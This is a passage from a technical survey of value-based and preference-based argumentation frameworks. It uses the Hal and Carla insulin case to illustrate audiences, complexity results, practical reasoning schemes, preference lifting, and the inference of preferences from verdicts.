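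- Need (life): Hal may take the insulin because he will die without it.
- Ownership (property): Hal must not take it because it belongs to Carla.
- Replacement (property): Hal must replace it after the emergency.

```
Need → Replacement → Ownership → Need
```

Need attacks Replacement because Hal would be right to save his life even if he could never replace the insulin. In a plain framework, none of the three arguments belongs to any extension, because accepting any one of them leads, through the cycle of attacks, to rejecting it. If an audience puts life first, Ownership's attack on Need fails, Need defeats Replacement, and the audience accepts Need and Ownership. If it puts property first, Need's attack on Replacement fails, Replacement defeats Ownership, and the audience accepts Need and Replacement. Need is objectively acceptable because it is accepted under both orderings.

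This holds for every cycle with an odd number of arguments and exactly two values. The arguments fall into runs that share a value. The two values alternate, so the number of runs is even, and an odd total then requires at least one run of even length. Every audience accepts the argument just after such a run. If the audience ranks that argument's value higher, the attack on it fails. If the audience ranks the run's value higher, the run starts with an accepted argument and alternates between accepted and rejected, so its last argument, which is the attacker, is rejected.

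The same reasoning explains why adding D to the insulin dispute does not harm A. A run of two property arguments, C and B, stands between D and A. If life ranks higher, B cannot defeat A, and if property ranks higher, D cannot defeat C, so D does not affect A under either ranking.

The theorem's condition rules out cycles within one value, which seems to exclude some reasonable disagreements. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a drug. The argument for treating each one attacks the argument for treating the other, and both concern life. A ranking of values cannot break this tie, because the same value is on both sides. Bench-Capon regards a cycle within one value as a sign of faulty reasoning. He treats an odd cycle as a paradox and an even one as a dilemma that people should resolve before they put forward arguments about what to do. That seems too hasty, because nobody in this example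 has reasoned badly, and the dilemma is what the doctor needs help with.

### Ranking fact above every value

In the usual telling, Hal checks that Carla has enough insulin left. Bench-Capon examines what happens without that detail by adding an argument F, that Hal is endangering Carla's life. F concerns life and attacks A. C attacks F in turn, on the grounds that Carla's life is not in danger if Hal compensates her properly. (Bench-Capon's version also has an argument about theft, which makes no difference to A.)

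A is now only subjectively acceptable. Surprisingly, only audiences that rank property above life accept it, even though it argues for saving a life. If life ranks higher, C's attack on F fails, F defeats A, and Hal loses. If property ranks higher, C defeats both B and F, and Hal wins.

The problem arises partly because val gives each argument only one label. C keeps the label "property" even when it is used against F to protect Carla's life. A separate argument that Hal will replace the insulin before Carla needs it, labelled "life", would defeat F for both audiences. A modeller's careless labelling can therefore change the verdict as much as a change of audience can.

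Bench-Capon attacks F with a factual argument, G, that Carla has plenty of insulin. This attack should succeed for everyone. But if "fact" were a value like any other, someone who wanted to condemn Hal could rank life above fact and keep F. Bench-Capon calls that wishful thinking and excludes it by requiring every audience to rank fact above all other values. Once G is added, both audiences accept A again.

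Facts can also be uncertain. If we add an argument H, that Carla does not have plenty of insulin, then G and H attack each other. Because both have fact as their value, they form a cycle within one value, and each audience now has two preferred extensions.

| | If G is right | If H is right |
|---|---|---|
| Life above property | {A, B, D, G} | {B, D, F, H} |
| Property above life | {A, C, D, G} | {A, C, D, H} |

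A fails only for someone who puts life first and believes that Carla is short of insulin. Bench-Capon concludes that a person who wants to persuade others of A has to settle the fact first, because a determined opponent can otherwise choose whichever belief suits them. The table also separates disagreement about the fact (the columns), which looking in Carla's fridge would settle, from disagreement about how to rank the values (the rows), which no observation would settle. A bare order over arguments would not distinguish the two.

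### The cost of asking about every audience

It is easy to compute what one audience accepts if no cycle of attacks contains only arguments with the same value. Removing the attacks that fail for that audience and computing the grounded extension takes time proportional to the number of arguments and attacks. Answering questions about all audiences is much harder because k values have k! complete rankings, which is 3,628,800 for ten values.

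Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that deciding whether at least one audience accepts a given argument is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed ranking of values, but finding one that works is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known method is fast in every case, and there probably isn't one. Deciding whether every audience accepts the argument is coNP-complete, the counterpart for problems where a "no" answer is quick to check, in this case with a single ranking under which the argument is not accepted.

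The proof turns a standard NP-complete problem into a VAF. The problem is whether a set of variables can be made true or false in a way that satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z".

1. For each variable, build a cycle of four arguments whose values alternate between "x true" and "x false". Whichever value ranks higher, the two arguments with that value win. A ranking of the values therefore amounts to a choice of true or false for every variable.
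2. For each clause, add an argument that attacks a target argument and shares its value, so that its attack cannot fail through ranking.
3. Let the arguments for "x true" and "x false" attack the clauses that those choices would satisfy.

An audience accepts the target only if every clause argument is defeated, so some audience accepts it exactly when some choice satisfies every clause. To get the result about all audiences, Dunne and Bench-Capon add one more argument, which has the same value as the target and is attacked only by the target. Every audience accepts this new argument exactly when no audience accepts the target.

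The difficulty comes from arguments that share a value. If each argument had a different value, an audience that ranked an argument's value first would accept that argument. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, use an example about city development to show why this fails when values are shared. Two arguments concern sustainability (S1 and S2), two the economy (E1 and E2), and two traffic (T1 and T2).

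```
S2 → S1     S1 → E2     E2 → S2
E1 → E2     T2 → E1     S1 → T1
```

Of the six possible audiences, only one accepts S1, and it ranks sustainability last. Ranking sustainability first does not help S1, because S2 attacks it and promotes the same value. Only E2 can defeat S2, so the economy must outrank sustainability. But E1 defeats E2, and only T2 can defeat E1, so traffic must outrank the economy. All six audiences accept T1 and T2. T2 has no attackers. T1's only attacker is S1, and the one audience that accepts S1 ranks traffic above sustainability, so the attack fails.

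Kim and colleagues proved that the two questions remain hard even when no value has more than two arguments and only one attack in the whole framework joins arguments with the same value. This disproved Dunne's conjectures that such limits would make the questions easy. They also found easier cases, including frameworks with at most two arguments per value in which the arguments divide into two groups with no attacks inside either group. Dunne's *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation* likewise describes the questions as resistant to efficient methods even under severe limits on the pattern of attacks.

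In practice, the amount of computation may matter little. Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve few values, and two values need only two computations. Dunne and Bench-Capon add that a real dispute has few participants, so nobody needs to check all possible rankings. A machine that serves the public is worse off because it may not know whose ranking applies. It may also need to determine whether accepting an argument depends on one particular comparison, such as life over property. Dunne and Bench-Capon showed that this problem is even harder under standard assumptions.

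### How an argument gets its value

So far the labels have been taken as given. Atkinson and Bench-Capon derive them with an argumentation scheme, which is a template for a common kind of argument with a list of critical questions for testing it. The conclusion stands provisionally, until someone asks a critical question that cannot be answered.

Their scheme for practical reasoning says that in certain circumstances someone should perform an action, to bring about new circumstances, which realise a goal, which promotes a value. Filled in for Hal, it gives argument A:

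- Circumstances: Hal has lost his insulin, and Carla's is within reach.
- Action: take some of Carla's insulin.
- New circumstances: Hal has had a dose, and Carla has less insulin than before.
- Goal: Hal does not fall into a coma.
- Value: life.

The scheme developed from one by the philosopher Douglas Walton, in which an agent ought to perform an action because it would achieve the agent's goal. Walton attached four critical questions to his scheme. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006) objected in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* that "goal" could mean three different things. In their example, someone in Liverpool plans to catch a train to London because a friend there is about to leave for Australia. The traveller could give the reason as being in London by half past four, seeing the friend before the flight, or friendship.

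The point of a trip to London can be the new circumstances it brings about, the goal it achieves or the value it promotes, and each allows different alternatives. If the point is to be in London, the traveller could drive there. If it is to see a friend, driving to Heathrow Airport to meet them would be enough. If it is friendship, a phone call and an apology might be enough.

Separating the three turned Walton's four questions into sixteen. Atkinson and Bench-Capon later added a seventeenth, about what other people might do. The table groups the questions by what they challenge and gives each one's number in the usual list.

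| Challenge | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| Facts and feasibility | Are the circumstances as described (1)? Would the action have these consequences (2), and would they bring about the goal (3)? Are the circumstances (12), the action (13), the consequences (14) and the goal (15) possible? Could other people's actions lead to a different outcome (17)? |
| Alternatives | Is there another way to get the same consequences (5), realise the same goal (6) or promote the same value (7)? |
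| Other effects | Does the action have a side effect that demotes the same value (8) or another value (9)? Does it promote another value (10), or prevent an action that would (11)? |
| The value itself | Does the goal promote the value (4)? Is the value legitimate (16)? |

Each question is a way to produce an attack and often indicates the attacker's label. B results from asking question 9 about A, because taking the insulin has a side effect that demotes property. F results from question 8, because taking the insulin may also demote life. Arguments that dispute the facts get the label "fact", so no audience can resist them by how it ranks values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon have also restated the scheme using a diagram of states and actions that marks whether each step promotes, demotes or does not affect each value, so that a program can generate the arguments. That version covered only the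 next step. Their paper *Taking the Long View* extends it to longer-term effects.

Unlike most of these questions, question 4 concerns the value, and people who rank their values identically can answer it differently. Two doctors may both put health first but disagree about whether a painful treatment that prolongs life promotes health. A VAF cannot represent their dispute, because val assigns an argument the same value for every audience. In *States, goals and values*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016) revise the underlying model so that it can record such disagreements.

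Question 16 asks whether the value should count at all. Suppose someone argues that Hal should take the insulin because Carla once insulted him, and labels this argument "revenge". An audience cannot reject the argument just by ranking revenge last, because an argument that nothing attacks is acceptable to every audience, however low its value. In the formal version of the scheme, a successful challenge under question 16 means that the value does not belong to V. That decision comes before any audience ranks the values, and Bench-Capon's framework assumes that everyone involved already agrees on it.

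## When preferences and values give the same answers

A VAF ranks values and a PAF ranks arguments, but for a single audience the difference is mostly notational. Kaci and van der Torre (2008) proved in *Preference-based argumentation* that every VAF with a fixed audience yields exactly one PAF. They also proved that every PAF comes from such a VAF, which is unique except for the names of its values.

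### The equivalence for one audience

To get from values to preferences, write > for the audience's ranking of the values. It is strict and may be incomplete. Then define the order over arguments by

```
X ⪰ Y   if and only if   val(X) > val(Y) or val(X) = val(Y)
```

This relation is reflexive because every argument has the same value as itself, and transitive because > is transitive. It is therefore a preorder, and together with the arguments and attacks it makes a PAF. The definition fully determines the relation, so there is only one such PAF. X ≻ Y holds exactly when val(X) > val(Y), so the same attacks fail in both frameworks and the audience accepts the same arguments.

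The construction in the other direction has three steps:

1. Put two arguments in the same group if they tie.
2. Give each group a value of its own.
3. Rank one group's value above another's if its members are strictly stronger.

The third step makes sense because if X ≻ Y, everything tied with X is also stronger than everything tied with Y. The order derived from the resulting VAF is the same as the original order.

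Two arguments tie exactly when they have the same value, because a tie between arguments with different values would require each value to rank above the other. The order therefore determines which arguments share a value and which value ranks higher, so the assignment of values is unique except for the values' names.

For the order A ∼ D ≻ B ∼ C, the construction gives one value to A and D and a lower one to B and C. The names of these values are arbitrary and could be life and property, or red and blue. Kaci and van der Torre use colours in their example, a family quarrel of eight arguments about whether a child may watch Barcelona play Arsenal on television. The top group, red, contains the argument that the match will be interesting and the argument that the child has an exam the next day. The bottom group, blue, contains the argument that children must go to school because education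 matters. When Kaci and van der Torre later give the arguments real values, the exam and school arguments both come under education, although the construction had put one in the top group and the other in the bottom. A "value" in this theorem is only a level of strength and need not be anything a person would want for its own sake.

Because of this equivalence, a fault in a preference-based framework can also appear in a VAF. In *Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Amgoud and Vesic turn the violin case into a VAF by labelling one argument "expert" and the other "child", with "expert" ranked higher. The same contradiction results. Neither label is a value in Bench-Capon's sense, but his definition of defeat applies to them as if they were.

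Converting values to preferences and back loses the difference between weighing two values equally and seeing only one value at stake. If someone considers life and property exactly equal, all four arguments about Hal and Carla tie, and the construction returns a single value for all of them. Every attack succeeds in the resulting PAF, just as it does for someone who sees only one value at stake, so the two people accept the same arguments today. But only the first could later decide that life matters more than property, which would separate A from B.

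Bench-Capon's own definition avoids this confusion only by not allowing equal values. An audience can rank two values or leave them unranked, and unranked values make the arguments incomparable, not tied. The difference between incomparable and tied doesn't affect which attacks succeed when there are only two values, but it can when there are three. *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which X attacks Y and Z, and Y attacks Z. If every attack succeeds except X's attack on Z, then Z must be stronger than X. This is possible if Y is incomparable to both, but not if Y ties with both, because X and Z would then tie as well.

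### Why the result stops at one audience

Kaci and van der Torre stress that their theorem covers one audience at a time. A PAF has no counterpart to the whole set of audiences, so it has no counterpart to objective acceptance either. Bench-Capon remarked in 2003 that a VAF becomes a PAF if each argument can have a different value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon later qualified this, pointing out that a PAF has a single order and hence a single audience.

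It is tempting to fill the gap by considering every possible order over the arguments, and to call an argument objectively acceptable if it survives under all of them. But this amounts to giving each argument its own value, and Bench-Capon observed that no attacked argument can then be objectively acceptable. The proof takes four lines:

1. Let Y attack X, and take an audience that ranks Y's value first.
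2. No other argument has that value, so every attack on Y comes from a lower value and fails.
3. The audience therefore accepts Y.
4. Y's attack on X succeeds, because X's value is not above Y's, so the audience rejects X.

By the same reasoning, an audience that ranks X's value first accepts X. So if each argument has a different value, then for every attacked argument, some audience accepts it and another rejects it. No argument is indefensible, and the only arguments every audience must accept are the unattacked ones.

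The more interesting agreements are possible because some arguments share a value. In the city development dispute that Kim and colleagues use, every audience accepts the traffic argument T1. T1 would be rejected if the arguments themselves were ranked with S1 at the top, but no ranking of values can place S1 above its attacker S2, because both have the same value.

### Hal and Carla under 24 orders

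Four arguments can be strictly ordered in 24 ways. If an attack fails whenever its target is preferred to the attacker, only the three comparisons along the chain D → C → B → A matter. Each can go either way, which gives eight patterns of defeat. The table shows how many orders produce each pattern and whether a ranking of life and property also produces it.

| Defeats | Strict orders | Accepted | Ranking of values with the same defeats |
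|---|---|---|---|
| D ⇒ C ⇒ B ⇒ A | 1 | {B, D} | only if life and property are unranked |
| D ⇒ C ⇒ B | 3 | {A, B, D} | life above property |
| D ⇒ C and B ⇒ A | 5 | {B, D} | none |
| D ⇒ C | 3 | {A, B, D} | none |
| C ⇒ B ⇒ A | 3 | {A, C, D} | property above life |
| C ⇒ B | 5 | {A, C, D} | none |
| B ⇒ A | 3 | {B, C, D} | none |
| no defeats | 1 | {A, B, C, D} | none |

A reasoner accepts A under 15 of the 24 orders, including the 12 in which A outranks B and the 3 in which B outranks A but C comes first and removes B. Reversing weaker attacks instead of dropping them gives the same 15. This count does not measure the degree of support for A, because there is no reason to think the 24 orders are equally plausible. The important difference is that both value audiences accept A, while a reasoner using any of the other 9 orders does not.

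A is rejected under nine orders, including D ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A. In this order, every attack comes from a stronger argument, so every attack succeeds and the verdict goes against Hal, as it does without preferences. No ranking of life and property can produce this order, because D ≻ C would require life to rank above property and B ≻ A would require the opposite.

The other eight fail for related reasons. Rejecting A requires B to outrank A. If the order comes from the two values, this means property ranks above life, so C outranks D and ties with B. C then survives D's attack and defeats B, so A is not rejected.

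Somebody with the order D ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A is not obviously mistaken. A person might hold that nobody may take another's medicine, even to survive, but that a poor person who has done so should not have to pay. This view is unusual but intelligible. The labels exclude it because they class A and D as the same kind of reason, so anyone who wants to include it needs finer labels or no labels.

### A family of orders, and what it costs

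The obvious repair is to use several PAFs with the same arguments and attacks, one for each audience. An argument is then objectively acceptable if it is accepted in every PAF of the family. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) describes a VAF in much this way, with each audience inducing its own graph of defeats over a shared set of arguments. For Hal and Carla, the family has two orders:

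```
A ∼ D ≻ B ∼ C
B ∼ C ≻ A ∼ D
```

A belongs to the extension under both orders, so the family of orders restores A's objective acceptance. If the family also included D ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A, A would no longer be objectively accepted. Somebody has to decide which orders to include, and this one is left out because A and D both concern life and must move up or down the order together. That reason comes from the value labels and is missing from a bare list of orders.

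The complete list is enough to recover the grouping, since A and D tie in every order, as do B and C. In that sense, a full family of PAFs contains the labels without their names. It stores them inefficiently, because k values require k! orders, one for each ranking, while a VAF needs only one label for each argument.

A defender of preferences could reply that nobody needs labels if the people concerned are known, because one can ask each of them to rank the arguments and check whether A survives under every ranking. This works for a committee of five, but it gives no grounds for predicting what a sixth person will accept, which someone preparing an argument for strangers wants to know.

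Airiau and colleagues studied a related question: when could a set of reported disagreements have come from shared values at all? They start from the defeats each person recognises and look for one set of attacks, one labelling and one ranking per person that would explain them. If the attacks are known and the labels are free, a person's report fits some ranking under three conditions:

- Every reported defeat is one of the attacks.
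- The attacks missing from the report form no cycle.
- No reported defeat runs from X to Y if a chain of missing attacks also leads from X to Y.

The last two hold because an attack is missing only when its target is stronger than its attacker. So if a chain of missing attacks leads from X to Y, Y is stronger than X, and X cannot defeat Y. In the insulin dispute, all eight patterns pass this test because each argument can be given its own value.

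If the labels are also fixed, an attack between two arguments with the same value always succeeds, and the comparisons between values cannot form a cycle. C must then defeat B, since both concern property. D's attack on C and B's attack on A cannot both fail, because the two failures require opposite rankings of the values. That leaves three of the eight patterns, which are the ones with an entry in the last column of the table.

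Some disagreements cannot be represented with values, even if we choose the labels freely. Suppose one person reports that X defeats Y, Y defeats Z and Z defeats X, and another reports no defeats among the three. The second person would have to rank Y above X, Z above Y and X above Z, which is circular. A family of PAFs cannot represent this disagreement either.

Both kinds of check are fast, since a computer can treat each person separately. The problem becomes NP-complete if nobody knows the labels and the number of values in the explanation is capped at three or more. Airiau and colleagues prove this by translating another problem into it, that of colouring a network so that no two linked points share a colour. For each pair of arguments, they invent a person who knows only those two and reports no defeat between them. If an attack joins the pair, that person must rank one argument's value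 above the other's, so the values must differ, just as the colours of linked points must. The proof relies on people knowing different arguments. If everyone knows the same arguments and two values are allowed, as for Hal and Carla, the check is fast again.

### Counting comparisons

Only pairs of arguments joined by an attack affect the result, so labelling arguments with values saves fewer comparisons than a count of all pairs would imply. Twenty arguments form 190 pairs and three values form 3, but if the arguments form a chain like Hal and Carla's, attacks join only 19 of the 190. In the quarrel about the football match, eight arguments form 28 pairs and attacks join only 5 of them. The six values that Kaci and van der Torre eventually name form 15 pairs, more than the 5 comparisons they might replace.

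Labelling arguments with values also takes work. For the chain of twenty arguments, one person using three values needs up to 23 judgements (20 labels and 3 comparisons), against 19 without values. Values save work when several people share the same labels. Five people who agree on the labels need 20 labels and 15 comparisons, or 35 judgements in total, whereas five separate orders need 95 comparisons.

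The saving also depends on having few values, and a few may not be enough. Airiau and colleagues construct disputes in which three values suffice for a person who may leave some of them unranked, while a person who must rank them all needs more and more values as the dispute grows. They report that this kind of gap was extremely rare in an experiment with randomly generated cases.

The advantage of labels is clearest when someone adds a new argument, such as F from the previous section, that Hal is endangering Carla's life. For an audience that ranks life first, the label "life" places F equal to A and above C, so F's attack on A succeeds and C's attack on F fails. Nobody has to consult the audience again to work this out.

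The PAF with the order A ∼ D ≻ B ∼ C does not rank F until someone compares it with A and with C. One comparison may be enough, since F outranks C by transitivity if it ties with A. Until then, F is incomparable to every other argument, so C's attack on F and F's attack on A both succeed. D still defeats C, so F is accepted and defeats A. The result is {B, D, F}, the same as with the label.

That agreement is luck, and it disappears if someone instead adds an argument W, that Hal should stay out because he would have to break a window. W attacks A. If W is labelled with the value of property, an audience that puts life first dismisses the attack and still accepts A. Without the label, the attack succeeds because nobody has compared W with A, and Hal's entry counts as wrong until someone does.

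Unlabelled orders have an advantage here. Someone might rank A above F because Hal will certainly die without the insulin, while Carla only might. A PAF records this with one comparison. In a VAF, A and F share a value, so F's attack succeeds for every audience. To express the ranking, the modeller would have to split "life" into something like "certain death" and "risk of death". Bench-Capon and Atkinson warn against mixing a value with a probability in this way.

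### Arguments that promote several values

The equivalence depends on each argument having exactly one value. Suppose R is the argument that Hal should leave the insulin because it is Carla's and she may need it to survive. R attacks A and promotes both property and life. Knowing that an audience puts life first does not settle whether R is as strong as A or weaker for that audience.

One answer is to judge R by its best value, which makes it as strong as A. Kaci and van der Torre call solutions of this sort ad hoc. One could equally say that R should outrank A, because it promotes two values and A only one. They propose instead to treat "life is preferred to property" as a statement about two sets of arguments, those that promote life and those that promote property. The sets may overlap, and some arguments may belong to neither. The statement then has at least three readings:

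- *Minmax*: every argument for life outranks every argument for property.
- *Maxmax*: at least one argument for life outranks every argument for property.
- *Minmin*: every argument for life outranks at least one argument for property.

Bench-Capon's framework has the minmax reading built in, but R makes that reading unusable. R is an argument for both life and property, so ranking one value above the other would require R to outrank itself.

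The other readings allow many orders, so Kaci and van der Torre add a rule for choosing one. With maxmax, they place every argument as high as the stated preferences permit, which they call optimistic reasoning. With minmin, they place every argument as low as the preferences permit, which they call pessimistic reasoning.

The optimistic order is built from the top down. A and D go at the top because they do not promote property, the less preferred value. B, C and R all promote property and go below. The pessimistic order is built from the bottom up. B and C go at the bottom because they do not promote life, the preferred value. A, D and R all promote life and go above.

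| Lifting | Order over arguments | R's attack on A | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | A ∼ D ≻ B ∼ C ∼ R | fails | {A, B, D, R} |
| Pessimistic | A ∼ D ∼ R ≻ B ∼ C | succeeds | {B, D, R} |

Whether Hal may take the insulin now depends on a technical choice about lifting. Both reasoners put life above property, and they agree about the arguments, the attacks and the values each argument promotes. But optimistic reasoning, despite its name, ranks R lower by treating it as a property argument, while pessimistic reasoning treats it as a life argument. The ranking of the values doesn't determine which is right. The pessimistic result seems more sensible in this case, because a threat to Carla's life should not count for less just because the insulin also belongs to her.

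The football quarrel shows a milder difference. The audience prefers health to short-term pleasure, education to enjoyment, and company to being alone. Optimistic reasoning accepts the argument about the exam and the argument that the child has already watched television three evenings in a row, so the child should not watch. Under pessimistic reasoning, both rank equally with the argument that the child wants to discuss the match with friends. They attack each other, and the grounded extension includes none of the three. Kaci and van der Torre give another example in which optimistic reasoning accepts nothing and pessimistic reasoning accepts two of three arguments, so optimistic reasoning isn't always the more decisive method.

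Some rankings of values cannot be turned into a ranking of arguments. Suppose a doctor considers three treatments. The argument for the first promotes health and comfort, the argument for the second health and economy, and the argument for the third comfort and economy. The doctor ranks health above comfort and comfort above economy. Under the maxmax reading, some health argument must outrank both comfort arguments. The first argument is itself a comfort argument, so the second must outrank the other two. But some comfort argument must also outrank both economy arguments, including the second. No order meets both requirements, and the minmax and minmin readings fail as well.

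The doctor's ranking is reasonable, so the problem is in how it is lifted to a ranking of arguments. Comparing the arguments by health first, then by comfort, would rank the first treatment above the second and the second above the third. Kaci and van der Torre leave such cases to further research and meanwhile rank all the arguments equally, so that every attack succeeds, as in Dung's basic framework.

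When arguments can promote several values, a VAF with a fixed audience therefore yields at most one PAF, and sometimes none. A PAF also no longer determines its values up to renaming. For example, if the audience's only preference is for whatever X and Y promote over the value Z promotes, the optimistic order is the same whether X and Y promote one shared value or two separate ones.

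## Inferring preferences from accepted arguments

The frameworks described so far start with a preference order over arguments and derive a verdict on each argument from it. Learning someone's preferences requires the reverse, because people usually show what they conclude and not how they rank the arguments. Zaninotto and colleagues study whether any preference order explains the verdicts, given the arguments and the attacks between them. A program that can answer this could learn a user's preferences without asking about them. It could also work out how much those preferences would have to change to alter the conclusions.

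A verdict marks each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. An order, which may contain ties, explains the verdict under a given reduction if the resulting defeats satisfy these rules:

- An argument is accepted exactly when all its defeaters are rejected.
- An argument is rejected exactly when at least one of its defeaters is accepted.
- Every other argument is undecided.

Grounded and preferred extensions both obey these rules.

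### A test for each reduction

For someone who reverses critical attacks, an explanatory order exists exactly when three conditions hold:

1. No attack joins two accepted arguments, or an accepted argument and an undecided one.
2. Every rejected argument attacks an accepted one or has an accepted attacker.
3. Every connected group of undecided arguments contains a cycle of attacks.

The first two conditions ignore the direction of attacks because the preference order can reverse any attack. Reversing an attack never removes a conflict, so two arguments that conflict in the original framework cannot both be accepted. It never creates a conflict either, so every rejected argument must conflict with an accepted one in the original framework. The third condition holds because every undecided argument needs an undecided defeater, so following these defeaters back eventually leads to a cycle. Under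 reversing, all the arguments in a cycle of defeats must rank equally, so none of its attacks was reversed and the cycle was already in the original framework.

If the conditions hold, a simple way to construct an order is to rank the rejected arguments equally at the bottom and the others above them. The undecided arguments need some further ranking among themselves. For a judge who accepts A and D and rejects B and C, this gives A ∼ D ≻ B ∼ C, the same order as ranking life above property. But the method uses no information about life or property, because it ranks accepted arguments above rejected ones regardless of their content.

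The other reductions have different conditions for explaining a verdict. The reduction that keeps an attack and adds its reverse requires the first two conditions and a weaker third one, that every undecided argument conflicts with some undecided argument. The reduction that drops only mutual attacks can explain a verdict only if Dung's framework without preferences already allows it. This is because the reduction only turns some mutual attacks into one-way attacks, and a valid verdict stays valid when the removed attacks are restored.

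Ordinary dropping takes the most work. If no argument is undecided, an order exists exactly when every rejected argument has an accepted attacker and the attacks among accepted arguments form no cycle. Those attacks must all fail, so each target must outrank its attacker, which is impossible in a cycle. If some arguments are undecided, the procedure of Zaninotto and colleagues starts by ranking all arguments equally, then lowers those whose attacks must fail. It stops when nothing changes or when an argument has been lowered so far that no order can exist.

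All four tests run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the dispute. For dropping, the power is three. (The paper's abstract promises this only "in most cases", but its proofs cover all four.)

### Coherent judges who look incoherent

The table applies the tests to five verdicts on Hal and Carla. In each, the judge rejects every argument outside the set.

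| Accepted | Drop | Reverse | Drop only mutual | Keep and add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {B, D} | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {A, B, D} | yes | no | no | no |
| {A, C, D} | yes | no | no | no |
| {A, D} | no | yes | no | yes |
| {A, C} | no | yes | no | yes |

Two judges with the same order, A ∼ D ≻ B ∼ C, may accept different arguments if one drops critical attacks and the other reverses them. The first judge accepts A, B and D, holding that Hal was justified, that Carla still has a claim against him, and that he need not pay. An observer who assumes that people reverse critical attacks will find no order that explains this, because B attacks A, and may conclude that the judge is confused. The second judge accepts only A and D. An observer who assumes that people drop critical attacks will make the same mistake about this judge, who rejects B even though its only attacker, C, is also rejected.

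An observer can guard against this by trying both reductions. Zaninotto and colleagues prove that any verdict that both dropping and reversing can explain can also be explained without preferences. When a verdict leaves nothing undecided, this follows because reversing requires that accepted arguments don't attack each other, and dropping requires that every rejected argument has an accepted attacker. Together, these are the rules for a verdict in the plain framework. So a verdict that depends on preferences fits only one of the two reductions, and an observer can learn something from it about the judge's method as well as the judge's preference order.

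This helps only if the judge sticks to one method. Dropping attacks in moral disputes and reversing them in factual ones seemed sensible in the insulin and violin cases, but a judge who does both could give a set of verdicts that neither reduction explains. Nobody yet knows how common this is. Zaninotto and colleagues leave experiments on when people use each reduction to future work.

### How little a verdict reveals

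Finding an order that fits is a long way from finding the judge's order. If a judge who drops critical attacks accepts A, B and D and rejects C, two things follow. A must outrank B, because otherwise B would defeat A. C must not outrank D, because D is the only argument that could defeat C. Nothing else follows, and 6 of the 24 strict orders meet both requirements:

```
A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C     A ≻ D ≻ B ≻ C     D ≻ A ≻ B ≻ C
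A ≻ D ≻ C ≻ B     D ≻ A ≻ C ≻ B     D ≻ C ≻ A ≻ B
```

B outranks C in the top row, and C outranks B in the bottom row. Of the 75 possible orders with ties allowed, 18 fit. The same orders explain why only A and D are accepted under reversing, so that verdict is no more informative.

We also cannot infer from the verdict whether B and C rest on the same value. If both concern property, C's attack on B succeeds, but B is still accepted because D has already defeated C. If C instead concerns fair dealing, and the judge values that less than property, the attack fails and B is also accepted.

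Asking the same judge about Coleman's original version, without D, can reveal more. If the judge accepts B along with A and C, B must outrank C, so B and C cannot rest on the same value. If the judge rejects B, C's attack succeeded. This could be because B and C share a value, because C's value ranks higher, or because the judge has never compared the two values.

Even when the labels are known, a verdict may not determine how someone ranks the values. In the earlier city development dispute, with its pairs of arguments about sustainability (S), the economy (E) and traffic (T), the six possible rankings produce only three verdicts:

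| Rankings of the values | Accepted |
|---|---|
| sustainability > traffic > economy; traffic > sustainability > economy | S2, E2, T1, T2 |
| sustainability > economy > traffic; economy > sustainability > traffic; economy > traffic > sustainability | S2, E1, T1, T2 |
| traffic > economy > sustainability | S1, E2, T1, T2 |

An official who accepts E1 must rank the economy above traffic, but could put sustainability first, second or last.

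Someone who can see which attacks the official recognises as defeats can infer much more about how the official ranks values. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* proves that the defeats determine a complete ranking if, for every two values, there is an attack between an argument for one and an argument for the other. The city dispute meets this condition, so each of the six rankings produces a different set of defeats. Asking people which objections they take seriously is therefore a better way to learn how they rank values than asking only what they conclude.

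People can also use the inverse problem to justify a decision they have already made. Lisowski (2018), in *Preventing Manipulation in Aggregating Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, considers someone who wants a particular argument accepted and looks for the ranking closest to their own under which it would be. That ranking can be very different from theirs. An official who ranks sustainability first, the economy second and traffic third can get S1 accepted only by reversing the whole order. An observer who saw only the verdict would then infer the opposite of the official's real priorities.

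### Listing every set of preferences

Earlier work tried to list all the preferences that fit a verdict. Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos (2024), in *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation*, extend a method that they first published in 2018. It takes a set of accepted arguments that do not attack each other and applies three rules:

- If a rejected argument attacks an accepted one, the accepted one must be stronger, unless another accepted argument that nothing attacks defends it.
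- If such a defender exists, the two arguments may stand in any order.
- If an accepted argument attacks a rejected one that does not attack back, the rejected one must not be stronger.

The program then combines the remaining options in every possible way. In one example with five arguments and five attacks, it lists 12 sets of preferences for one preferred extension and 4 for the other. The number of sets grows exponentially, and the program became impractical beyond 12 arguments for grounded extensions and 16 for preferred ones. A faster version picks one permitted option at random for each pair. It took no more than a millisecond on disputes of up to 60 arguments, but it returns only one of the possible sets.

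Mahesar and colleagues say that dropping and reversing would both work, because the accepted arguments do not attack each other. The insulin dispute is a counterexample. Given {A, D}, the rules imply that A outranks B and that C does not outrank D. Reversing then gives {A, D} again, but dropping gives {A, B, D}, because nothing defeats B once D has defeated C. The experiments probably didn't reveal this because every test input was already an extension of the plain framework.

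The rules can also require unnecessary preferences. In a chain V → W → X → Y → Z, the plain framework accepts V, X and Z. The program requires Z to be preferred to Y because W attacks X, which defends Z. But V defeats W, so the framework accepts the same arguments even if all five are equally preferred. This supports Zaninotto and colleagues' remark that the 2018 method is incomplete. They suggest looking for an order with as few strict preferences as possible, which in this case would have none.

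*Computing Argument Preferences and Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, a shorter paper by Mahesar, records why each accepted argument survives. An argument that withstands an attacker without help gets a "direct" preference over it, and one that another argument defends gets an "indirect" preference. The distinction helps explain a verdict, but "preference" is a misleading name for the indirect kind. In Coleman's version, A survives because C defeats B, which doesn't show that anyone thinks A is stronger than B. The 2024 rules correctly allow any order between A and B in that case.

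### Preferences over assumptions

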